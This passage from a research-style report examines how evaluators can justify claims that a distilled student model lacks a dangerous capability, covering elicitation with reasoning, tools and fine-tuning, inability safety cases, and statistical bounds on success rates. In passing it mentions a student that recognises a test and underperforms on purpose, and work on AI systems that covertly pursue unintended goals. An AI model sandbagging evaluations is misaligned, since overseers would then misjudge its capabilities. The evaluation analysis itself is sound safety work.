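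The method depends on the model getting the related facts right. On one question set, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. A student model that makes many mistakes about a subject may therefore gain less from reasoning about it, although this work includes no test of that on small models.

### How much a small student has stored

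In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested small models, including distilled ones, to separate facts that a model has not stored from facts that it has stored but can't produce. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, they gave the model the original text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They counted a fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task, and as known only if it was right more than half the time on each of four ordinary questions about the fact. Two of those questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band first played at a club instead of where the band first played.

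GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, as measured by whether they could reproduce them in context, yet without reasoning they failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when asked directly. Direct recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Technical details about dangerous pathogens are presumably rare in training text too, so asking a large model directly may well underestimate what it has stored about them.

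Among the Gemma 3 models, all of which are distilled, the 27-billion-parameter model had failed to store 23% of the facts and the one-billion-parameter model 85%. Most of what the smallest model gets wrong is therefore probably missing, and reasoning can't recover much of it. In models built for reasoning, it recovered only 5–20% of the facts that were not stored, compared with 40–65% of those that were stored but not directly known.

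A sceptic can object that Calderon and colleagues' check on storage is itself a test. The smallest Gemma may have stored some facts that neither task brought out, and the researchers admit that their tasks could miss some. In their results, a model almost never knew a fact without reasoning after failing to reproduce it in context (fewer than 0.5% of cases), but this is only mildly reassuring because their definition of knowing is so demanding. The sceptic would still have to explain why the supposedly hidden facts become so much easier to find as the models grow, and a simpler explanation is that the smaller models have limited room to store facts.

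Multiple-choice tests also avoid part of the recall problem. Models in this study did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they had to recognise it among four options. A near-chance score on a multiple-choice test is therefore somewhat better evidence of missing knowledge than a failure on an open question, if the student can handle the format.

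These results show that a test without reasoning cannot by itself support the strongest absence claim, that the capability is not stored in the weights. The claim that nobody can reach the capability with a stated effort also fails if the developer left out reasoning and repeated sampling, since any user can ask a model to think first or ask it again. The results are much weaker evidence against an absence claim about a very small student that was tested with both and still scored near chance.

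### Low scores that a little training reverses

Distillation can lower a student's score without removing the capability behind it. In 2026, researchers trained pretrained students, including Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, on other models' replies to everyday chat requests, a small-scale form of sequence distillation. They then gave each student 200 problems from each of four benchmarks. Scores mostly held up on the MMLU knowledge test and an instruction-following test, but some students did much worse than before on the two mathematics benchmarks.

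Qwen students also got worse when they trained on replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger than they are, so imitating weaker teachers doesn't explain all of the decline.

The researchers then trained the affected students a little more, on replies to ordinary chat requests that the same students had written before distillation. These replies could hardly have taught them olympiad mathematics, yet most of the lost performance usually came back quickly. The students must have kept the ability to solve the problems while their scores were low.

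The researchers tentatively suggest that the students did worse because distillation pushed them into the teacher's style of reasoning, which they used badly. Several smaller experiments fit this explanation. The students did better when the researchers began their answers for them with a few lines from the original model. Training on lists of numbers written by the teacher, which contain no reasoning style to copy, did much less damage. In another experiment, the researchers tied the teacher's replies to a label in the prompt, and the students' scores fell only when that label was present.

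Other attempts at recovery worked less well. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, restored the scores of some students but not others. Sampling up to 64 answers per problem narrowed but did not close the gap between one distilled student and its original. When the researchers changed all the weights during distillation instead of training a small add-on, the Qwen students still recovered fully, but a 70-billion-parameter Llama student did not. An evaluator who tried only one of these methods could easily have concluded that the loss was permanent.

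A low score straight after distillation of this kind can't support a claim that the capability is gone from the weights. Nor can it support a claim that the capability is out of reach, unless that claim covers only efforts smaller than a brief round of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that the cost of good data might hold attackers back, but here the recovery needed no data on the missing subject. It did need replies from the student model as it was before distillation, but if the student was built on an openly available Qwen or Llama model, anyone can download the original and generate them.

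The result applies to students that had the capability before distillation, not to a student that started from random weights, which has no earlier behavior to return to. Because MMLU scores barely moved, a change of reasoning style probably doesn't explain why the company's student scored 27% on a four-option knowledge test. It would more plausibly explain a low score on a long task, such as working out why an experiment failed.

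### Facts from documents and tools

When a passage supplied facts that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had never learned, the models could use them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, measured how much this ability can help a small model. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion. The researchers distilled some students on the teacher's written reasoning alone. They trained others on records of the teacher working as an agent, searching Wikipedia, running code and using the results to decide what to do next.

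HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require two linked facts. The scores below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Reasoning, no tools | Reasoning with retrieved documents | Agent with search and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B student | 13.2 | 29.2 | 34.6 |
| 1.5B student | 23.8 | 37.6 | 43.0 |
| 3B student | 26.8 | 40.6 | 48.4 |
| 7B student | 31.0 | 42.8 | 51.2 |
| 32B teacher (prompted only) | 36.8 | not reported | 56.4 |

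With search, the smallest student nearly matched a teacher 64 times its size that answered without search, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student outperformed that teacher. An evaluator who tested either student without tools would have seen no sign of this.

But the students had to learn how to use the tools. When Kang and colleagues merely prompted the undistilled models to act as agents, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 2.4% and the 1.5-billion-parameter model 8.6%, both worse than without tools. The models often wrote code that would not run. A modest amount of training fixed this, using 1,000 HotpotQA questions, 2,000 mathematics problems and four high-end graphics processors.

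HotpotQA is also the most favourable case, because some of the training questions came from it. On Bamboogle, another set of two-fact questions, the smallest agent scored 17.6%, while the teacher scored 60.8% without tools. On MuSiQue, which requires three linked facts, the smallest agent scored 7.0%. Tools helped the smaller agents get facts more than they helped them judge what to look for. These agents searched less often than the larger ones and tended to rely on the first document they found, even when it lacked the answer.

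Chan, Nanni and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models*, found a similar effect in a specialised field. They collected 989 web pages on medical conditions from Britain's National Health Service and had GPT-4o write 1,000 symptom descriptions from imaginary patients. A model had to name the condition after seeing summaries of the five pages that a search program ranked as most relevant. The right page was among the five only 76% of the time, so a model that relied on the documents could not be expected to score higher.

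An ordinary Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters named the right condition 38% of the time from memory and 54% with the pages. The researchers also distilled DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, into students as small as 1.5 billion, using its reasoning on 2,000 similar cases. The smallest student, which fits on a laptop, scored 53% with the pages, almost as high as its teacher's 56%. Without the pages, the teacher scored only 44%. The patients were artificial, and GPT-4o wrote their complaints from the same pages the models later searched, which probably made the right page easier to find than it would be for real patients.

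Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, reports much worse results. When small models could not answer a question from memory, he gave them a passage containing the answer. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters then answered only 14.6% of these questions correctly, and a 360-million-parameter model answered none. Adding passages also made the models fail many questions they had previously answered correctly. In most failures, the output had little to do with the passage.

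This is a real objection to the idea that documents make up for whatever a small model lacks, but the experiment probably understates how well the models can use documents. Pandey ran most of the models in a compressed 4-bit form and accepted only answers that matched the expected wording. When he accepted looser wording, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose to about 21%. He also chose passages by checking that they contained the answer's text. His collection held only about 2% of English Wikipedia, yet it yielded a passage for three quarters of the questions, so some of the passages probably mentioned the answer without helping a reader reach it. With no special training, Kang and colleagues' undistilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% on HotpotQA when it ran its own searches, compared with 29.2% without tools.

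For the smallest models, the two sets of results agree better than they seem to. Pandey's models failed without training in how to use documents, and so did Kang and colleagues' smallest models until they had some. Chan and colleagues found that their smallest models gained much more from documents after distillation taught them to reason about such material. An evaluator who pastes a passage into an untrained student's prompt and sees no improvement has therefore learned little about what the student could do after a few thousand training examples.

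Access to documents and tools does not refute the strongest absence claim, that the capability is missing from the student's weights, because a student that looks up a fact may have nothing about it in its weights. It does refute the claim that nobody can reach the capability with a stated amount of effort, if the developer tested the student only from memory. It also supports part of Barnett and Thiergart's argument about in-context learning, because models can take missing facts from the prompt. The evidence that a small model can acquire missing skills in the same way is weaker, because the students needed training to use the documents well. If a document already contains the dangerous details, the relevant question is how much a weak student helps someone who could simply read it.

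### How much elicitation is enough

Barnett and Thiergart say that to assess misuse by people, evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. If evaluators are better at elicitation than any likely attacker and still find nothing dangerous, they may reasonably conclude that the model adds little to the risk. This standard concedes a good deal to the other side, because it allows that evaluators could in principle support a claim about what a stated level of effort can elicit. But Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators meet the standard in practice, and they think it extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or elicit too little.

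Some developers already describe their testing in these terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' published safety policies, partly on how well they justify the claim that their elicitation matches what potential attackers would do. One policy, which earned 75% on this point, commits the developer to fine-tuning the model, optimising prompts and connecting the most helpful tools, and to scaling this effort to the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers wanted the policy to specify those resources, including the amount of computation for fine-tuning. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether the developer tried hard enough.

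Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers when the developer keeps the weights private, because they can fine-tune the model directly or test a version without safety training, while an attacker has only the public service. They lose this advantage if the developer releases a student's weights or someone steals them. Barnett and Thiergart note that attackers are then "on essentially the same footing as the evaluators". Developers are most likely to release the weights of small students, because people want to run them on their own machines.

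The standard also depends on who the attacker is. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outdo amateurs but perhaps not a nation-state, whose abilities are hard to judge because the relevant information is classified. They add that a state might have little reason to use a model that doesn't exceed human abilities, since it could hire experts instead. A weak student would be even less attractive to a state, so the more realistic concern is an amateur or a small group with some technical skill.

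Such a group could download the student, let it reason, sample many answers, give it a search tool and fine-tune it on a few thousand examples. Kang and colleagues used four graphics processors for the fine-tuning, as did Chan and colleagues for their smaller students. If the company plans to release its 27% student, its evaluators would have to try at least this much before claiming that an amateur can't reach the capability.

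Barnett and Thiergart don't extend the standard to AI systems that act on their own. A system with harmful aims might use abilities that no human evaluator had elicited, so beating human attackers would not be enough.

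## The case for absence claims with stated limits

Nobody can try every way of eliciting a capability, but people who hold the middle view think a developer can claim absence if it states how often the student might still succeed, at which tasks, and after how much elicitation. Suppose the company with the 27% student went on to fine-tune it on 3,000 relevant examples, give it a search tool and set it 300 open-ended tasks drawn at random from a described pool, and the student failed them all. The company could then say, with 95% confidence, that under these conditions the student succeeds at no more than about 1% of tasks from that pool.

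An absence claim with stated limits adds a rate to the claim that nobody can reach the capability with a stated amount of effort. It doesn't settle whether the weights contain the capability. An outsider can check the claim, and anyone who finds a better elicitation method can show where it stops holding. To turn it into an inability argument, the company still has to explain why a student model that fails the evaluation tasks can't help someone cause harm.

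### From a feared harm to a set of tasks

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual form of an inability argument. The paper is about AI systems that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, but the argument applies to any dangerous capability. Evaluators graph the capabilities that could lead to harm and their dependencies. They design and run tasks to measure each capability, convert each result into a probability that the model can do the task, and combine these into a probability for the dangerous capability as a whole. In practice, evaluators usually leave the graph implicit and assign no probabilities.

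The argument needs four assumptions:

- The graph includes every capability that could let the model cause harm.
- The tasks cover every capability in the graph, or failure on the tasks used reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
- The tasks are realistic enough for the results to predict what the model does in use.
- The elicitation brings out something close to the model's best performance, or the evaluators know how to estimate the shortfall.

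Balesni and colleagues think all four conditions are hard to satisfy. For the first, they note that experts have no agreed way to check that a list of threats is complete. The second is especially hard to satisfy for a capability as broad as virology, because a test can easily miss important skills.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked example for cyberattacks. It starts from a specific risk, for example that a system lets a technical non-expert attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It replaces the attack with proxy tasks, which evaluators can run safely and which should predict success at the real thing. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find and exploit a weakness to reach a hidden string of text. To set the threshold, evaluators would measure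 how well non-experts and apprentices do on the same challenges with only internet search. Developers should test at least the easiest routes to harm, because a system that fails at those is unlikely to manage harder ones.

The company could do the same for biology. It would have to specify whom the student might help, choose tasks that this person would find hard and a trained biologist would not, and measure how well both perform without the student. Without that baseline, nobody knows what score on the company's four-option test would indicate useful help.

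Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose testing elicitation by checking whether a model can quickly learn the proxy tasks when evaluators fine-tune it on human demonstrations. They call this the "gold standard" for inability arguments but list ways it can fail. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, or the model may be able to do the task only by a strategy they don't show. Balesni and colleagues give the example of evaluators training a model on exact mathematical solutions to physics problems when it solves them best by simulation. Evaluators could easily make this mistake with a distilled student. If the student does badly at mathematics because it has copied its teacher's style of reasoning, more demonstrations in that style might not help.

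### Leaving a margin

Evaluators can rarely be sure they have seen a model's best performance, so many safety frameworks require results well below the dangerous level. Engineers use similar margins for physical structures. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of fasteners on critical structures, which often have a safety factor of four or more. When a factor that large is impractical, engineers can inspect more often, add process controls, or assume worse conditions.

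The European Union has also made this practice part of its policy. Companies that sign its code for general-purpose AI must sort risks into tiers with built-in safety margins, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Evaluators can measure a margin by setting easier versions of the dangerous task, as Clymer and colleagues suggest. If two models both score zero on the full task, but one nearly completes it and the other fails even the simplest version, the second is much further from being dangerous. A failing score on expert virology questions would therefore be more reassuring if the company's student also failed undergraduate ones. If it did well on those, a little more elicitation might be enough for it to answer the expert questions too.

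The right size for the margin is hard to determine. Project Naptime's scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's score fourteenfold, so a safety factor of four would not have been enough. A safety factor is also harder to interpret for a test score than for the load on a bolt, because nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its score doubles. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer only 25% for its allowance for later improvements in elicitation. The developer's policy refers to a "safety buffer", and the reviewers wanted to know which improvements it had considered and whether it had used forecasts to set the buffer's size.

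A student with open weights needs a wider safety margin than one that stays on the developer's servers. Clymer and colleagues note that a developer can watch for advances in scaffolding and withdraw a model that becomes dangerous, but only if its weights are secure. Once the weights are public, people can keep improving the scaffolding and retraining the student for years, and the developer can't recall the copies.

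The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, a summary of work by Goemans and colleagues, judges the template good enough for systems with sufficiently low capabilities, but adds that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, expect developers to rely less on inability arguments in the long run, because the most capable systems will eventually cross the thresholds. Small students may stay below them for longer, but small models are improving too, as Gemma 4 shows, so a developer can't assume that an argument made for last year's student also covers a new one of the same size.

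### What zero successes can show

Suppose a student succeeds at a randomly drawn task with probability $p$, and that the trials are independent. The chance that it fails all $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 30 failures in a row, the bound is about 10%, and after 300 it is about 1%. (The exact number for 1% is 299.) Medical researchers use the rule to bound the risk of complications that have not yet occurred in a trial. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, cite a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand for the warning that seeing no events doesn't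 justify concluding that the risk is zero.

The rule of three works only on tests where a model without the capability scores close to zero, so it doesn't apply to the company's four-option test. Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, but guessing makes it hard to detect a small amount of knowledge. Suppose the test had 400 questions and the student either knew an answer or guessed blindly. If it scored 27%, the 95% upper bound on the share of answers it knew would be 8%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 9,000 questions, even if the student scored exactly 25%. On open-ended tasks, it would take 299 attempts, all of them failures.

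Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Evaluators choose a threshold rate $p_0$, run $n$ independent trials, count $k$ successes, and ask whether they can conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$. The rule of three covers the case where $k$ is zero. If the student succeeds once, a 1% threshold requires 473 trials instead of 299.

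An evaluation can easily fail to show that a harmless student is below the threshold. If the student's true success rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of failing all 299 trials, and at a true rate of 0.1% the chance is 74%. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. A test with 100 trials has no power for a 1% threshold, since even 100 failures leave the upper bound at about 3%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published data and report that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims implied. Those models may well lack the capabilities, but the evaluations included too few trials to show it.

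Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose sequential testing to reduce the number of trials. After each trial, evaluators compare how probable the results so far would be at a dangerous success rate and at a safe one, and they stop when the ratio of these probabilities crosses a set limit. On average, this takes up to 40% fewer trials when the capability is absent. The guarantee depends on fixing the stopping rule beforehand. Evaluators who restart the count after every success, perhaps with a slightly different prompt, will eventually get 299 failures in a row from almost any weak student.

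Testing more capabilities raises the chance of missing at least one that is present. If a student has ten dangerous capabilities, each at a rate of exactly 1%, and evaluators run 299 independent trials for each, the chance that at least one gets a clean result is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error by the number of capabilities. Colombi and colleagues give the corrected rule of three for $M$ categories as $\ln(M/\alpha)/n$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted error and $n$ is the number of trials. Ten capabilities and a 1% bound require about 530 trials each. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a version of the Simes correction, which is less strict.

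### How far a clean result should change a belief

A 95% bound doesn't give the probability that the company's student is dangerous, because that depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test and how much the result should change that belief. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, APIsec Research Labs, calculates the size of that change for red-team tests, in which evaluators try to get harmful outputs from a model.

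Kaur compares two hypotheses. In one, the model produces harmful output at an elevated rate $p_u$, and in the other at an acceptable rate $p_s$. If none of $n$ independent prompts produces harm, the odds in favour of the elevated rate are multiplied by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n$$

To shrink the odds to a fraction $\tau$ of what they were, evaluators need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p_u)/(1-p_s)\right]}$$

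With an elevated rate of 1% and an acceptable rate of 0.5%, each clean prompt reduces the odds of the elevated rate by about half a percent. It takes 138 clean prompts to halve the odds and 458 to cut them tenfold. If both rates are a hundred times lower, a tenfold cut takes about 46,000 prompts. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare catastrophic ones.

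Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and that the harm rates are assumed. The rates also depend partly on a model's willingness to produce harmful output, so the prompt counts don't apply directly to tests of a student model's knowledge of biology. A claim of absence may also require an acceptable rate of zero instead of 0.5%, in which case halving the odds takes only 69 prompts and a tenfold cut takes 230.

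The number of prompts matters much less when the test discriminates well between models with and without the capability. Kaur writes $q_1$ for the chance that a testing procedure gets a positive result from a model with the property and $q_0$ for the chance that it gets one from a model without it. The evidence from a single clean run, measured in bits (one bit halves the odds), is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right|$$

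If a test gives a positive result 90% of the time when the capability is present ($q_1$) and 10% of the time when it is absent ($q_0$), one negative run divides the odds that the capability is present by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. To get the same evidence from a plain benchmark with rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, evaluators would need about 4,400 prompts, all with negative results. But if $q_0$ is 85% and $q_1$ is still 90%, five independent negative runs provide only 2.92 bits in total, less than one negative run of the first test.

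This helps evaluators distinguish elicitation from teaching, which is the problem the sceptics raise. More retraining makes a test more likely to reveal a hidden capability, but it also makes a model without the capability more likely to learn it during the test, as the comparison model did in the arithmetic experiment. Good evaluators therefore look for the amount of retraining that best separates models that hide the capability from models that lack it, which may be less than the most they could do.

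Evaluators need estimates of $q_1$ and $q_0$ to calculate the strength of a clean result. To estimate $q_1$, they need to run the same procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the procedure succeeds on them. The Frontier Model Forum also lists "appropriate controls and baselines" among the things that make an assessment valid.

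For a distilled student, the teacher is a poor positive control, because knowledge may be easier to elicit from a larger model. A better control would be a student of the same size that learned the subject and then had it suppressed, like the pretrained student in the Korean experiment. That experiment also had a negative control, a comparison model that was never trained on Korean. However, a few control models aren't enough to determine whether a relearning test catches 90% of students with a hidden capability or only 60%. A reliable estimate would require dozens, which is affordable at 100 million parameters but expensive at the size of a commercial student.

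### When trials fail together

All of these calculations assume that the trials are independent, and in practice they often are not. Many benchmarks contain groups of prompts that share a template or paraphrase one another, and a student that fails one prompt in a group will probably fail the rest. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

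where $m$ is the average size of a group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. Suppose the company's 300 tasks came from 30 templates, ten from each. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth about 158 independent tasks, and the bound on the success rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If the ten tasks in each group always succeed or fail together, the company has only 30 independent trials and a bound of about 10%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model that represents the correlation directly.

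Repeated samples from the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur found that Anthropic, in its 2023 model card for Claude 2, sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts that led to a harmful response. The model card gives a rate per prompt, but readers can't work out the rate per response, which is what a user would experience. If a student model answered one biology question 300 times, the results would show a good deal about its ability on that question and almost nothing about its ability in the rest of biology.

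The count can also mislead in an expert attack. If a specialist sends a student a hundred messages and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial would have to start from the beginning, with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Evaluators also have to exclude refusals from the count. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test a version of each model that doesn't refuse, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. They cite cybersecurity tests that Meta described as run "without guardrails", although the models still refused some requests. If the company's student refused 200 of its 300 tasks and failed the other 100, the rule of three would give an upper bound of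 3% on its success rate for the tasks it attempted and no information about the ones it refused.

The most serious failure of independence is one that affects every trial. A student may fail all 300 tasks because it handles the answer format badly, because distillation left it with a style of reasoning it can't use, or because it recognises the test and underperforms on purpose. In any of these cases, it would also fail 3,000 more tasks under the same conditions, and the calculated bound would keep shrinking even though the student was no safer. A new operator or random seed wouldn't help. Evaluators would have to change the conditions, for example by fine-tuning the student, adding tools or using a different answer format.

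Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators can make statistical predictions about other tasks from the same set, and the rule of three gives one such prediction. Their objection still holds for tasks outside that set and for stronger elicitation, because the rule doesn't bound the success rate in those cases. Kaur makes the same point about prompts, arguing that a clean result on one distribution of prompts doesn't limit the harm from another unless something links the two.

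### An example with numbers

Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its student kept the dangerous capability. The company has a test, perhaps a well-designed relearning test, that reveals the capability in 90% of students that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those that don't. Out of 100 such students, 20 would have the capability, and 2 of them would get a clean result. The other 80 would lack it, and 72 of them would get a clean result. Only 2 of the 74 students with clean results would have the capability, so a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 2.7%.

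Suppose the elicitation is weak, perhaps because the evaluators allowed the student no reasoning and no tools, and the test reveals the capability in only 30% of the students that have it. The test then misses 14 of the 20, so 14 of the 86 students that test clean have the capability. A clean result therefore lowers the probability only to 16%. The company would need nine independent clean results from the weak test to match one from the strong test. If the weak test kept missing the same students, no number of repetitions would be enough.

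Goemans and colleagues note that their template treats every claim as either true or false, and suggest that assigning probabilities could show more accurately how much assurance it provides. The starting probability is hard to choose. For a distilled student, much of the relevant information comes from its training history. Balesni and colleagues give an extreme example: someone who knows GPT-2's architecture and training data can conclude, without running any test, that it can't process audio. Few distilled students allow so clear a conclusion, but their histories still differ enough to affect the starting probability. The starting probabilities in this table are illustrative, since nobody has measured such rates.

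| Training history of the student | Before the test | After a clean result, strong test | After a clean result, weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, and a teacher that went through unlearning and relearned slowly | 5% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Random starting weights, and an unlearned teacher that nobody has checked | 20% | 2.7% | 16.3% |
| Pretrained starting weights, and a teacher that knows the subject | 80% | 30.8% | 75.7% |

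After the same clean result on the same strong test, one student is at less than 1% and another is at about 31%. The company's flagship model never went through unlearning, so its 27% student probably belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the top. That student has also had only a weak test.

Whether a remaining probability is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Kaur proposes a standard decision rule, under which a developer releases a model only if the odds that it is dangerous are below the harm from an unnecessary delay divided by the harm from releasing a dangerous model. If the developer considers a dangerous release a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to be below 1 in 100. The student that started at 5% meets this threshold after one clean result from the strong test, the student at 20% after two, and the student at 80% after three,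 if the tests are independent.

A developer can misuse this method by counting the same evidence twice. If the developer lowers its starting probability because the student relearned slowly, it can't then count the slow relearning as a clean result that lowers the probability again. A developer could also choose a convenient starting probability. Publishing that probability and the reasons for it would at least let an outsider substitute a different one and redo the calculation.

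The student's size also affects the starting probability, and may matter more for some kinds of capability than others. The smallest Gemma 3 had not stored most of the facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, so a company with a student that small could reasonably start with a low probability that it remembers rare technical details about a pathogen. The company would have less reason to assume that the student had lost the ability to reason about such details when someone supplies them.

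## What a student keeps and loses: reasoning against factual recall

Distillation can give a student better reasoning but worse factual recall than an undistilled model of the same size. A developer who tested only the student's recall could therefore underestimate its reasoning. For models trained in the ordinary way, it is reasonable to guess that a model with poor recall is weak in other ways too, since bigger models usually beat smaller ones at nearly everything.

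### The same teachers with two kinds of student

He et al. provide the most direct evidence. Their students were one-billion-parameter models from OLMo-2, whose developers publish the training data and intermediate checkpoints. The teachers were OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions. Some students started from random weights and others from a checkpoint that had seen 4 trillion tokens. Both groups then trained on the same mixture of web pages, scientific papers, encyclopaedia articles, mathematics and instructions, so that mixture can't explain any difference between them.

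The researchers varied the weight on the teacher from 0 to 1, tried both directions of the divergence, and sorted their tests into groups. In the reasoning tests, the student wrote out solutions, mostly to mathematics problems. In the factual recall tests, it answered open questions, such as trivia, without answer options or documents. Another group consisted of multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and common sense, including MMLU.

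For students that started from random weights, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and recall over ordinary training. Recall began to decline only when the teacher's signal was weighted heavily, especially with the reverse divergence. Distillation also improved reasoning in pretrained students, but at every setting tested, their recall was lower than that of a pretrained student that continued with ordinary training.

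The table gives average scores, in percent, for the pretrained student with the 7-billion-parameter teacher. "Standard distillation" means the forward divergence with equal weight on the teacher and the text. The last row shows a modified method that He and colleagues designed after working out what was going wrong.

| Student | Reasoning | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 10.5 | 27.2 | 27.5 |
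| Ordinary training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 41.3 |
| Standard distillation | 36.1 | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Modified distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 49.3 |

The distilled students still gained facts overall, but fewer than students given ordinary training. Average recall rose by 1.8 points under standard distillation and by 3.1 points under ordinary training. A company that distils into a pretrained student therefore can't assume that the process removed any hazardous knowledge the student already had.

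A shortage of facts in the teachers can't explain the slowdown either. The smallest teacher was no better at recall than the pretrained student, but the two larger ones were clearly better, and their students showed the same trade-off. He and colleagues repeated the experiment in a different model family, with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, and found the same pattern, though the curves were noisier. Both students are small, and few other developers release the checkpoints needed for this comparison, so nobody knows how large the effect is in a commercial student.

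### Why the remaining facts are hard to learn from a teacher

He and colleagues trace the slowdown to the teacher's uncertainty. They measure it with entropy, which for a teacher's probabilities $p_T$ over the vocabulary is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log p_T(v)$$

A teacher that gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.33. One that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens has an entropy of about 2.3.

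The teachers' predictions were much more certain on mathematics and instructions than on ordinary prose. When one token is drawn at random from the mathematics or instruction data and another from the web, encyclopaedia or scientific text, the teacher has lower entropy on the first about three quarters of the time or more. This is probably because the next symbol in a worked calculation is often forced, while an article could continue in many ways. In every type of text, the less certain a teacher's prediction was, the less often its top choice matched the real next token.

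The researchers then looked at which facts a student learns first. They sorted the recall-test questions into fifths by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer, and checked whether the student's top choice for that token was right. After its 4 trillion tokens of ordinary training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth where the teacher was most certain and only 5% in the fifth where the teacher was least certain. Most of the facts the student had yet to learn were therefore ones the teacher could help with least.

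He et al. sorted facts by uncertainty rather than rarity. The two probably overlap a good deal, since Calderon et al. found that even very large models have the most trouble recalling facts from rarely viewed pages. If so, a pretrained student would be slow to learn the technical details of an obscure pathogen through distillation.

The last part of the explanation concerns the strength of the training signal, meaning how hard one training step pushes the student's score for the right answer upwards. Let $p_S$ and $p_T$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the right answer. With a temperature of 1, the signals under ordinary training and under standard distillation are

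$$g_{\text{ordinary}} = 1 - p_S, \qquad g_{\text{distil}} = (1-\alpha)(1-p_S) + \alpha\,(p_T - p_S)$$

Ordinary training keeps raising the probability that the student assigns to the right answer toward 1, while the distillation term raises it only to the teacher's level.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.02. If the teacher gives it 0.90, the signal is 0.93, nearly as strong as the 0.98 of ordinary training. If the teacher gives it only 0.03, the signal falls to about 0.50, roughly half. If the student later reaches 0.20 and the teacher is still at 0.03, the teacher's term turns negative and pulls the student back down, which leaves a signal of about 0.32 against 0.80. (He and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which doubles the weight of the teacher's term, so for facts the teacher is sure of, the distillation signal can be stronger than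 the ordinary one.)

In their measurements, the signal for the facts the teacher was least sure of was about half as strong as in ordinary training. This is because they set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the ordinary term half its usual weight, and only that term is left when the teacher contributes nothing. A developer that trained only on the teacher's probabilities would have no ordinary term.

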